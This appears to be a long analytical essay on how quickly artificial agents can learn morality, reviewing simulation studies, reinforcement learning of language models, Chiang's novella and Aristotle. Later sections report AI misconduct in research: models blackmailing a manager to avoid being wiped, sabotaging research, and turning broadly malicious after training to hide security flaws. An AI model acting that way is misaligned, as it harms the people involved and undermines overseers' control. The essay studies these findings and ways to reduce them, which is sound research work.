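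Stenseke compared three ways of rewarding agents. Selfish agents gained reward by protecting their own food and safety, a second group gained it from praise and lost it from blame, and a third had a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. After 1,000 simulated days, the mixed agents had the lowest death rate, 1.84 on the paper's scale. The praise-and-blame agents did less well, at 2.22, partly because praise encouraged them to give away food they needed and attempt hopeless rescues. A population that did no learning had a rate of 2.45, and the selfish agents had the highest, 3.04.

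In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same aims. This lowered the mixed agents' death rate slightly, to 1.80, but raised the selfish agents' rate to 4.08. Copying is fast, and here it spread the virtues of agents that scored well, whatever the score measured.

Three numbers that shape conduct over hundreds of encounters look more like dispositions than a rule for one game. But Stenseke assigned a virtue to each situation in advance, with cries for help always going to courage and beggars to generosity, so the agents never have to recognize what kind of situation they are in. The virtues also never conflict, as they would when telling the truth is unkind. Stenseke acknowledges both simplifications, but a child's moral education consists largely of learning to recognize situations and handle such conflicts.

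### Learning compared with selection

BridgeWorld also shows that a population's moral character can change even when no agent learns. The program replaces dead agents with newcomers, usually by averaging the virtues of two randomly chosen agents, but one time in twenty it gives the newcomer random virtues. In the runs without learning, each agent's three virtue scores stayed fixed for life. Yet after 1,000 days the population's average courage had fallen from about zero to −0.45, and its average generosity to −0.28. The bravest and most generous agents died more often and left fewer descendants.

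That is selection between fixed moral types. It shows which types last in a given world, and its speed depends on how often agents die and are replaced. It gives almost no evidence of how quickly one agent could become braver or kinder through experience. A chart of the population's average courage can look the same in both cases, so selection and individual learning are easy to confuse in a simulation.

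In Stenseke's other runs, both processes operate together. Unlike human children, newcomers inherit what their parents have learned, because they start with their parents' current virtues. Only a comparison with the runs without learning can separate the effects of the two processes, and the result is not always clear. For example, praise and blame had an advantage of 0.23 over no learning, which was less than half the standard deviation among the runs without learning.

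Selection could produce moral agents quickly in calendar time, because a computer can run through generations very fast. Some researchers have proposed evolving whole networks until a virtuous one appears, but Stenseke considers this impractical because the search would be enormous and might never find one. Another problem is that selection keeps whatever survives in the simulated world. In BridgeWorld, it reduced courage and generosity, though nobody had chosen either outcome.

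### A conscience for text adventures

Text adventures, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands, contain far more varied situations than any of these games. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 of them from the 1980s publisher Infocom, which together have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Students spent six months marking the morally relevant events in more than 400,000 lines of source code. They recorded whether each event was good or bad, whether it affected the agent or others, and how serious it was on a scale of one to three. Murder counts as three, theft as two and attempted theft as one.

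The games' own points often reward immoral actions. An agent earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard, for example, but none for helping an old man. On the routes that human experts took through the games, 17.2 percent of the actions that scored points were marked as immoral. An agent trained only on these scores could learn to be cruel wherever that helped it advance.

In the experiments, a small language model suggested commands and a Q-learning network chose between them. Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained on human judgments of short scenarios. If the conscience rated a command immoral, the program subtracted 10 from that command's Q-value, which in effect banned it. Training ran for up to 15,000 steps in eight copies of a game at once, with at most 100 actions per episode.

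The conscience reduced the average immorality score per episode by 39 percent, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The paper also includes a figure of 64 percent, which doesn't match its averages.) The agents' progress through the games hardly changed. Misconduct fell in 22 of the 25 games, but about half of the total improvement came from two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*.

Most of this improvement came from the conscience filtering the agent's choices, not from the agent acquiring a moral disposition. The filter reduced immoral actions at every step of training, including the earliest. Switching it off would probably remove most of the improvement.

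Hendrycks and colleagues also subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for every immoral action, so that it could learn from the penalty. When they used the conscience to identify immoral actions, the score fell to 2.15. When they used the students' marks instead, it fell to 1.26, about 60 percent below the untreated agent's score. More accurate labels therefore made a large difference without any additional training. The conscience was right on only 63.4 percent of a hard set of moral questions, so many of its penalties must have been wrong or missing, and running more episodes with the same conscience would not have fixed those errors.

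The agents also got less moral education than such rich games could offer, because they earned under 4 percent of the available points and so saw little of the stories. Human experts, who finished the games, averaged an immorality score of 14.12 because the plots sometimes require misdeeds. A low score can therefore mean that an agent behaved well or that it didn't get far enough to face serious temptation. When the researchers divided immorality by progress to allow for this, the agents with a conscience did worse than the human experts.

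### Trolleys on a grid

More recent agents do better if designers tell them precisely what to avoid. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds based on versions of the trolley problem. An agent has to reach a goal square while a trolley approaches people, animals or robots. The agent can walk, stand still, pull levers and push whoever is next to it. In one world, it can let the trolley kill five people, divert the trolley onto a track where it kills three, or push a bystander into the trolley's path, which kills the bystander and saves the five. The agent earns 100 points for reaching its goal, and loses 1 for every step and 100 if the trolley hits it.

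These points don't count other people's deaths. A separate moral cost does, using a ranked list of norms that the designers choose. The norms are weighted so that a small improvement on one counts for more than perfect conduct on all those below it. Suppose that avoiding personal harm, such as pushing someone, ranks above reducing the number of deaths, with weights of 200 and 1. Diverting the trolley then scores (200 + 0.4) ÷ 201, or 0.997, because it avoids personal harm and spares two of five lives. Doing nothing scores 0.995, even though all five people die. Pushing the bystander scores 0.004, although it saves the most people. A high score therefore shows that the agent followed a particular ranking.

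Rosen and colleagues report results for fourteen combinations of a world and a ranking. In twelve of them, agents trained on the ordinary points alone with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scored below a random agent. This is probably because they had learned to head for the goal and ignore the trolley, while a random agent sometimes bumps into a lever. When designers subtracted the moral penalty from the reward, PPO did best in all fourteen, scoring from 0.79 to 0.996.

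Methods that try to earn points while keeping moral cost below a limit had mixed results. One, constrained policy optimization, scored between 0.47 and 0.91. Another scored below the random agent in thirteen of the fourteen cases. So even in 2026, success on these tasks depended a good deal on how the designers included the moral cost in training.

The best agents were trained on the same moral cost that the benchmark uses to judge them. Their results show that agents can learn from reward to make a sequence of moves that respects a ranking of norms, when someone has already written out the ranking and can measure every violation. They don't show that an agent would recognize harm by itself. The simulation even labels each figure on the grid as a human, an animal or a robot. The random agent's score of 0.955 in one of the self-sacrifice worlds is another reason not to read the scores as degrees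 of virtue.

### Moral rewards for language models

Language models start with far more moral knowledge than an agent that begins with an empty table of numbers, but they don't always act on it, so they still have something to learn from reward. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and a game about paying into a common pot. The models often failed to act morally even when the instructions set out the moral context, particularly when acting morally would lower their payoff.

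Tennant and colleagues later tried this on Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google. The model read a description of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, chose a move and received a reward. Training took 1,000 episodes of three or five games each, so at most 5,000 games. This was enough for the model to learn the moral strategies that the researchers rewarded. Training could also make a model unlearn selfish play it had learned in earlier training, and some of the new strategies carried over to other games of the same type.

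This is better evidence of generalization than the earlier tables of eight numbers could provide. But the four new games resembled the training game, since the model again chose between two moves for points. A model that doesn't betray its partner in these games might still lie in a business letter. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that the similarity between the games, together with the large number of training steps, makes it hard to tell whether the model had learned a principle.

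Researchers can also train agents on worked answers instead of by trial and error. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) calculated the best choices of a selfish player and of a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on those choices. The model doesn't have to find good conduct by chance before training can reinforce it, which probably saves many episodes, but the designers have to know the right answers beforehand.

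An and Du used written dilemmas instead of games. They began with 680 scenarios on which human annotators disagreed about the better of two actions, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label the right choice under utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. Claude labeled killing him as the utilitarian choice and refusing to kill him as the choice under the other two theories. For training by reward, An and Du kept only scenarios where the theories disagreed, which left 119 for training and 50 for testing.

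Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, first trained on some of the written reasoning, in equal amounts from all three theories, to learn the format. Three copies then went through up to 150 steps of reinforcement learning, each with a different theory as its target. The model wrote four answers at a time, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Choosing the recommended action earned 3 points, choosing the other action lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. Words typical of the theory earned up to 2 more points, so a wrong choice with the full word bonus still scored 1, compared with 3 for a right choice with no bonus.

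On the unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological copy's score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Scores for the three theories add up to one, and the formula that produces them exaggerates differences in how often the model agrees with each theory. With one plausible setting of that formula, agreeing with the three theories in 70, 60 and 60 percent of cases would give scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, almost exactly the scores the model had before training. The large rise for utilitarianism therefore doesn't mean that the model changed three quarters of its answers.

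The reported gains are also based on each copy's best score at any point in training. The utilitarian copy scored highest at the end, but the deontological copy peaked at step 75 and then declined. Using test results to choose the best point tends to overstate how well a method works. The third copy got worse at virtue ethics as training went on. An and Du suggest that the original model already leaned toward virtue ethics, scoring 0.586, so training had less to add. That explanation seems incomplete, since the score had plenty of room to rise.

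Still, 150 training steps on 119 dilemmas changed how a model answered dilemmas it had not seen, which is fast. The same training could make a model more or less willing to kill the wounded soldier, depending on which moral theory it rewarded. The test prompt also began with a statement that the model faced a moral dilemma and a request to consider the situation carefully. A model that passes has therefore shown only that it can write an answer that applies a theory when it has been told the question is a moral one.

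## The view that a moral upbringing cannot be hurried

People who think a moral upbringing cannot be hurried would find An and Du's 150 training steps far too few to produce good judgement. Some of them think judgement consists of countless particular experiences that no shorter set of lessons can replace. Others follow Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues of character only by acting well again and again. Some also suspect that a learner has to deal with others whom it can really hurt, help or disappoint. Each of these claims may be true of people without implying a minimum time for machines.

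### Experience that nobody can summarize

If a friend has written a bad novel, the rule "be honest but kind" doesn't settle whether to tell him. The answer depends on whether he asked, whether the book is already at the printer, whether he has just lost his job, and how he took criticism last time. A rule for each of these would need exceptions, and so would the exceptions. People with good judgement manage without a rulebook, apparently by drawing on hundreds of earlier conversations, some of which went badly. If only the full record of those conversations contains everything they know, then teaching a summary of it can't replace the experience or save time.

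In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), Ana Alvarado spends years raising a digital being called Jax. She concludes that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", and that the common sense people get from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create. This is a fictional character's opinion, and she forms it when Jax is well short of twenty.

The phrase comes from mathematics. A sequence of digits is compressible if a program shorter than the sequence can print it. A million alternating zeros and ones are easy to compress, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed. Most sequences are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of any given length can be compressed by more than ten binary digits.

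Much of human experience is repetitive, and people forget most of the repeated parts, such as ordinary breakfasts. Ana's argument therefore has to be that something important remains once the repetition is removed, and that it can't be reduced to rules. That may well be true. But a neural network stores what it learns in a very large number of adjustable values rather than as rules, so it could hold judgement that nobody could write down. The argument is therefore strong against programmers who hope to list the principles of common sense, but weaker against an agent that goes through the experiences itself.

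Another mistake is to confuse length with duration. If somebody tosses a coin once a minute for a year, no program is likely to shorten the list of results, but a computer can read the list in a moment. Incompressible experience may likewise reach an agent at high speed, or reach many copies that then share what they learned, as in Cannell's proposal. Some processes have a stricter property, in that nobody can find out how they end without working through every step, but a faster computer still gets through the steps sooner. Only steps that happen outside the computer at their own pace, such as a person's reply, set a minimum in calendar time.

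Researchers could test how far judgement can be compressed by training one agent on a full record of varied situations and another on a much shorter selection or summary, then comparing them on cases neither has seen. If the second agent did as well, more of judgement could be compressed than Ana thinks.

### What happens to the digients

In the novella, a company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", talking digital pets that live in a virtual world. The company runs them fast while they learn to see, move their limbs and handle objects, so a few months of their own time take about a week. It slows them to real time for language and social life, so that people can teach them. To save time, it uses trainers in Australia, England and America and keeps the lessons going around the clock.

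Later, researchers copy digients that have learned to read, put them on islands stocked with books and teaching software, and run the islands at high speed without any people, hoping a civilization will develop. At first the digients keep to their school hours out of habit. Then they abandon their routines, treat every object as a toy, and gradually lose their skills. The researchers try again with more varied groups, automatic incentives, and hardships that penalize idleness. A few of these groups avoid going feral, but none makes any technological progress.

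Another owner, Derek, thinks the researchers should have expected this, because minds need other minds to cultivate them. He points to feral children and to children who fail to thrive in orphanages. Chiang decided how the experiment would turn out, so it is no evidence about real machines. The digients were also run at high speed without carers, and if Derek is right, the islands would have failed at any speed. Speed is a problem because human carers can't keep up. Ana herself tells a possible investor that a large enough population of digients could one day manage without people and would then be safe to run fast, though this is a sales pitch. The abandoned digients are too unaggressive to become cruel, so even as a thought experiment the islands concern education more than morality.

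A newer breed of digient can study alone at high speed for weeks of its own time and does better than Jax's breed on mathematics tests, but it is obsessive and asocial. One of them, Drayta, wants only to solve puzzles. Another, Andro, is an excellent assistant to the man who trained him but won't work for anyone else. A software firm tries filtering his senses so that each new owner looks and sounds like the old one, but this fools him for a couple of hours at most. The firm then retrains earlier saved versions of Andro. After several years it has one that will work for anybody, and it sells hundreds of thousands of copies.

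Even in a story about the slowness of upbringing, only the first agent has to be raised slowly. Ana accepts that people can copy a digient's whole experience as often as they like, and says each copy would deserve respect because it would have lived a lifetime. A developer would have to pay for a twenty-year upbringing only once. But this would be risky, because a flaw that appeared in the eighteenth year might force the developer to go back to the fifth.

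### Chiang on real machines

Chiang himself has defended a milder version of Ana's view. In a conversation published in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang explained that the novella was a response to stories where somebody flips a switch and a robot becomes a competent, obedient servant. He said that a trustworthy human servant takes at least twenty years of effort to produce. He sees good reason to think that the process is "irreducibly complex" and that perhaps nobody can do it faster.

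The twenty-year figure comes from human beings, who spend much of that time growing. A four-year-old's brain is still immature, so she can't skip ahead however good her teachers are. The length of human childhood therefore reflects both learning and growth, and a machine would only need to learn.

Chiang also told Erickson that paying somebody to raise such a being might not work, and that carers might need to be emotionally involved. This is plausible, although Ana begins as a paid trainer and becomes devoted to Jax on the job. The software business could be a greater obstacle. Chiang remarked to Yeh in a 2019 conversation, *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, that Apple had released ten versions of the iPhone during his cat's lifetime. In the novella, the company that runs Jax's virtual world merges it into a newer one that he can't enter, and he loses most of his friends.

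Chiang's doubts about present AI are not only about speed. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Crockett (2025) asked him about the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that people might give AI good values by caring for it, as they do with children. Chiang replied that a parent teaching the golden rule asks a child to imagine how she would feel in someone else's place, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that can do this. He also thinks that current AI systems have no preferences or subjective experience, and that making language models bigger won't give them either. In his account, respecting a colleague means balancing the colleague's preferences against your own, which a system without preferences can't do.

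If he is right, a slow upbringing would fail as surely as a fast one, so the argument is not really about time. It also assumes that moral conduct requires feelings, which Railton disputes. Chiang told Crockett that the executives of ExxonMobil had almost certainly learned the golden rule as children, and "look how well that turned out," which suggests that even twenty years of human upbringing does not guarantee moral conduct.

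### Habit according to Aristotle

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE) divides virtue into two kinds. Intellectual virtue comes mainly from teaching, and so needs "experience and time". Moral virtue, which includes courage and justice, comes from habit. People don't have it by nature, but their nature allows them to acquire it, whereas a stone can't be trained to rise by throwing it upwards. People have sight and hearing before they use them, but they acquire virtues, like crafts, through practice. They become builders by building, and Aristotle writes that "we become just by doing just acts".

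In this passage, from the start of Book II, Aristotle mentions time only in connection with intellectual virtue. For moral virtue he requires repeated action. Rusnak and Seals (2025), in *EudAImonia*, a paper on virtue ethics and AI, read him as insisting on time and experience for both kinds. Aristotle had little reason to separate years from repetitions, because a person gets only so many occasions in a year to be brave. A computer can get through many more repetitions in the same time. Rusnak and Seals mention AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game *StarCraft* from the equivalent of two hundred years of continuous human play. If repetition were enough, an agent could fit a lifetime of practice into a short training run.

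The passage of time probably contributes to moral development in people, who sleep on what has happened, calm down and grow up. An artificial network's weights stay the same between training steps, so a week's pause between lessons would make no difference to it. This suggests that a machine's moral upbringing requires repetition rather than time.

In Aristotle's account, people still need years to acquire practical wisdom, which Rusnak and Seals call prudence. They use it to find the mean between cowardice and recklessness in a particular case. Rusnak and Seals say that prudence explains the difference between a child with good intentions and an adult who can see how to carry them out. It doesn't reduce to principles, and people learn it partly by imitating somebody who already has it. But prudence is an intellectual virtue, so what takes time is gathering experience. The question is again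 whether an agent can gather that experience faster.

What an agent repeats also matters. The language model that Tennant and colleagues trained practised only a choice between two moves, which is a small part of moral learning. Rusnak and Seals point out that an algorithm picked at random could save a newborn baby if its only other option were to kill it. In their view, a virtuous character also involves the right motives and a certain inner life, and they doubt that today's systems have a coherent will to connect motives with actions. They still propose a method for training language models in virtue using feedback from another AI, presumably because they think good conduct is worth having even when the model's character is in doubt.

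Practice can also do harm. Aristotle observes that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, and that nobody would need a teacher if it didn't. If an agent had a poor teacher, such as the unreliable conscience in Hendrycks and colleagues' text adventures, faster training would give it more practice at the wrong thing before anyone noticed.

### Lessons in order

Aristotle says that the habits people form from youth make "all the difference". This suggests that early lessons affect what people can learn from later ones. Kohlberg, Goertzel and Pitt all made the order of development central to their accounts.

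The order in which a child learns moral lessons might matter. She can't see what is wrong with breaking a promise until she understands that other people rely on what she says. Later she learns that some promises are worth breaking, such as a lunch date she could keep only by leaving an injured stranger by the road. If she had learned the exceptions first, she might have concluded that promises are optional. Order may also matter for habits, since it is harder to replace a bad one than to form a good one from the start.

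In the novella, digients also need certain experiences before they can make mature decisions, and skill in argument can't replace those experiences. A company wants digients as sexual companions. Marco, one of Derek's digients, argues that he should be free to let it change what he likes, because Blue Gamma chose his present likes. Derek has no good answer, but he remembers from college that being good at debate doesn't make a person mature. Ana says that Jax would need some experience of jobs and romance before she could respect his decision to accept the company's offer.

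If moral learning had to follow a fixed order, developers would gain less from running copies in parallel, but the evidence for such an order is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Kohlberg's subjects went through his stages in sequence, perhaps only because brains mature or because adolescents meet more of society. Language models read most of their training text in shuffled order and still pick up a good deal of moral knowledge, although acquiring moral dispositions could depend more on order.

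This claim can be tested empirically, and more easily than most. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same episodes, one in order of difficulty and the other in random order, and then compare how they behave in unfamiliar situations. If the order made no difference, the claim would be false for that kind of agent, though perhaps still true of children.

### Partners with something to lose

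The argument from relationships has to be assembled from several writers. Aristotle says that people become just or unjust through their dealings with others. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter about the novella, the philosopher Catherine Stinson thinks that human-level AI would need to act in the physical and social world, and cites experts who recommend the guided, active learning that children get from toys and caregivers. If people raised such a system well, she suggests, they might trust it to make its own decisions instead of trying to control it. Her case is mainly about intelligence, and she doesn't say that a caregiver must be capable of suffering. Meghan O'Gieblyn argues that comparisons with parenthood are common in this field, in an essay described in The New York Review of Books' *Against Slop* (2026). Such comparisons don't show which parts of parenthood a machine would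 need.

Chiang comes closest to saying what a simulated partner would lack. Several days after a bad quarrel, Marco and his brother Polo ask Derek to restore them to the week before, so that the fight will never have happened. He refuses and tells them they will have to forgive each other or live with being angry. In most simulated training, the designers reset the partner after every episode, so the agent never has to apologize or win back anyone's trust. Ana makes a related objection to the company that wants the digients as companions. Its customers could change what a digient enjoys, or keep restoring an earlier version until they got one that suited them, and she sees no give and take in that. A simulated partner might also have no interests, in which case betraying it would hurt nobody.

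Designers could fix some of this by no longer resetting partners and by letting grudges last. Suppose they went further and made a simulated friend whose words, and whose coolness after a betrayal, matched a real friend's exactly. Training adjusts an agent only according to its observations and rewards, so if those were the same, the agent would change in the same way whether or not anybody had been hurt. If real partners matter because of how they respond, then a good enough simulation can replace them. Whether anyone can build one is an empirical question, which researchers could study by training some agents with people and others with simulated people, then comparing how the two groups treat new human partners over several months. Simulated partners would probably do worst at slow responses, such as a gradual loss of trust.

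Someone might still insist that moral learning requires real stakes. On this view, an agent that has only been kind to simulated partners has never been kind, however convincing they were. No experiment could refute this, because it is a claim about what virtue is and predicts no difference in conduct. It deserves to be taken seriously as ethics, but it doesn't show that an agent trained in simulation would treat people any worse. The agent's beliefs about its partners could affect its conduct, though. If it found out that none of them could suffer, it might conclude that harm had never mattered, and researchers could test for that.

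Real stakes would not necessarily require real time either. The digients have feelings and can still run at high speed, so a fast simulation could in principle contain partners who suffer. But an agent learning from its mistakes over a million episodes would hurt a great many of these partners. Human volunteers could at least agree to the risk, but they would trust, resent and forgive at normal human speed.

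## The view that human writing does most of the teaching

A language model has already picked up a good deal of moral knowledge from its pretraining text, whereas people discussing how quickly simulation could teach morality usually assume a learner that starts with almost nothing. On the view discussed here, the model learns most of its morality from that text, and later training mainly selects and strengthens one of the characters it can already portray. Moral training can then be very fast, but only because people spent centuries arguing about how to behave and writing down what they thought. Heyes's West African cooks similarly start from a recipe for bitter manioc that none of them had to discover.

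### Characters in the training text

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they say others had it before them. They start with how a model continues a story. In their example, which a pretrained model helped to write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and how far David will go. A pretrained model can also represent saints, swindlers and science-fiction robots, and Marks and colleagues call all these characters personas. When people chat with a model, it is continuing a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and post-training refines the model's representation of that character.

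On this account, how far a lesson generalizes depends on what sort of character would give the trained answer, because each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to put security holes into code without telling the user. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither. A programmer who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and the training apparently shifted the whole character in that direction. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the broader change disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this with the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

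If moral traits come in bundles, a few examples can select a whole character, and a bad one as easily as a good one. A developer who wants an honest, considerate model would not need to teach honesty separately for shop counters, reports and lost wallets. This would help explain how An and Du changed a model's verdicts with only 119 dilemmas, since its training data presumably already included plenty of utilitarian and deontological argument.

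Some of the evidence comes from studies of models' internal activity. One that Marks and colleagues cite examined GPT-4o after narrow training had made it broadly malicious. The internal pattern that most strongly controlled this malice also became active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found that the direction separating the Assistant from other characters exists in models before any post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may be one-sided, because patterns from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates.

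A more serious worry is that the account is hard to disprove. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then said that the equation was correct, which people in books or on web forums don't usually do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and lacked the skill, like an author who gets a fact wrong. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for nearly any behavior that doesn't look human. They are themselves unsure how complete their account is.

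### Moral categories before moral training

If models learn morality from text, moral distinctions should already be present at the end of pretraining. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for them in seven pretrained models and in the post-trained version of each. The models came from four families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers classified moral concerns using moral foundations theory, which distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

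They first gave each model about 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation. In one of the scenes for care, a man snickers as he passes a cancer patient with a bald head. About 200 further scenes showed people breaking mere conventions. As a model reads, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activity. For each layer, the researchers calculated:

direction for care = average activity on care scenes − average activity on contrasting scenes

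They then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern, based on how far the activity each post produced lay along this direction. They had not used these posts to find the directions.

Yu and colleagues could separate the moral text from the comparison text in all seven pretrained models and for all five foundations. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and the smaller ones are slight. At the smallest gap, a moral text would outscore a comparison text about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The researchers also took the result from whichever layer separated the texts best, which somewhat overstates how well the models separate them.

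Post-training had uneven effects on how distinct the moral foundations were. In the smaller Llama model, care became more distinct by 0.35 standard deviations, while in the smallest Qwen model all five foundations became less distinct. The clearest improvement was in consistency. In some layers of the pretrained Llama models, a direction pointed the wrong way, so moral text scored below the comparison text. Post-training cut the share of such layers from 33 to 4 percent in the smaller Llama model and from 25 to 3 percent in the larger one. If post-training were the source of a model's moral categories, they should be missing beforehand and clearer afterwards, but neither is generally true.

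To test whether the directions affect a model's behavior, Yu and colleagues added multiples of the direction for one moral foundation to a model's activity while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers about that foundation shifted almost linearly with the size of the multiple. This steering also shifted answers to a different questionnaire about values and to a question about political views, in the pattern that psychologists find in people.

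This shows that the directions can influence a model's answers, but not that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes. The researchers steered each model at the layer that responded best. Their tests were questionnaires, mostly built on English text, and they list as a limitation that they did not comprehensively measure how steering affects models' behavior in use. Yu and colleagues traced moral knowledge, which a model can have without any moral disposition. For example, a model would need a good representation of cruelty to write a convincing sadist.

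Changing a model's training text is a better way to test whether that text affects its conduct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding machine-written documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved systems cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Human writing is therefore a mixed influence, since it contains moral principles such as the golden rule but also many stories about murderous computers.

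### Why Claude 4 failed its tests

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies behaved very badly in invented workplace dilemmas. In one, a model that can read a firm's email discovers that a manager named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause of this behavior and tried to remove it.

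They considered whether the company's rewards had accidentally encouraged blackmail, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They favor the explanation that the safety training was nearly all chat and included no examples of a model using tools such as email. They think the model had no relevant lesson to apply, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

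One piece of evidence is that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a different, randomly chosen name. It still misbehaved often under the name Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct more firmly to the Claude character than to AI systems in general. Kutasov and colleagues then trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI behaves well. Misconduct fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail or resembled the tests.

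They also note that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new training. This counts against the idea that the rewards had taught the misconduct. But the experiment used reinforcement learning tasks chosen to make models less harmful, so the result is weak evidence about whether Claude 4's training in coding and other skills had done damage.

### Examples with and without reasons

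Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the AI resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced the model's average rate of misconduct across the tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

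The researchers then changed how they produced the responses. They added an instruction to the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted it before training. The AI in the transcripts behaved as before, but the responses now tended to explain its conduct. In one response produced without the instruction, an AI that inspects damaged ships' propellers dwells on a rival system's failings, then declines to sabotage it. In one produced with the instruction, an AI reasons that changing performance data would falsify records, and looks for an open way to object to an unfair comparison. Training on responses produced with the instruction cut misconduct to about 3 percent.

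A different set of examples worked far more efficiently. In these, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the model is never in the tempting situation itself.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
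| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Three million tokens are a little over two million words, or roughly 25 novels. The advice-trained model also did best on overall misbehavior in an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many situations besides the three tests. Training on the imitation tests did not reduce misconduct on that assessment. Anthropic had meanwhile used imitation tests to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

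The advice data came from a pipeline with six steps:

1. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long description of how the model should think and behave, is divided into smaller sections.
2. A model invents difficult situations of moderately high stakes in which a user might ask for help.
3. Claude drafts the user's message.
4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it.
5. Claude writes a first answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
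6. Claude rereads the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

In one exchange, a security expert for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act on more than a tenth of the network without human approval. Claude asks why an earlier automatic response had cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests that machines could take small, reversible steps alone while people approve the serious ones. It declines to name a figure.

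Kutasov and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out one step at a time. Without step 4, misconduct was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19 percent, close to the 22 percent of a model with no extra training. The advice format therefore contributes little by itself, and nearly all of the reduction in misconduct depends on the final rewrite.

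The researchers conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct can work better than demonstrating it, and that doing both is best. The ablation supports this less directly than it seems to, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may improve its tone, judgment and caution about acting alone as well as its reasons. The advice was also not wholly independent of the tests. The pipeline began from a summary of the behavior that worried Anthropic, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and the power grid example is about keeping people in charge of machines.

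Who wrote the training answers matters more for the question of speed. Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on answers it had written itself. Given the constitution and time to revise, it could already answer as a decent adviser would, yet it blackmailed people. The 3 million tokens seem to have turned moral knowledge it already had into conduct, with some help from the constitution. That is much less than teaching a model morality from the beginning, and it is strong evidence that later training selects from what the model has learned by reading.

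Educators have a related dispute about examples and principles. Han, an educational psychologist, argues in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* that AI research favors examples, since networks that learn from cases outperform programs made of if-then rules. Han also distinguishes imitation, which is copying an act, from emulation, which is working out the approach behind the act and using it elsewhere. The 10,000 bare refusals seem to have produced mostly imitation. The better data were still examples, but they showed enough of the thinking to make emulation possible.

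### Documents and stories

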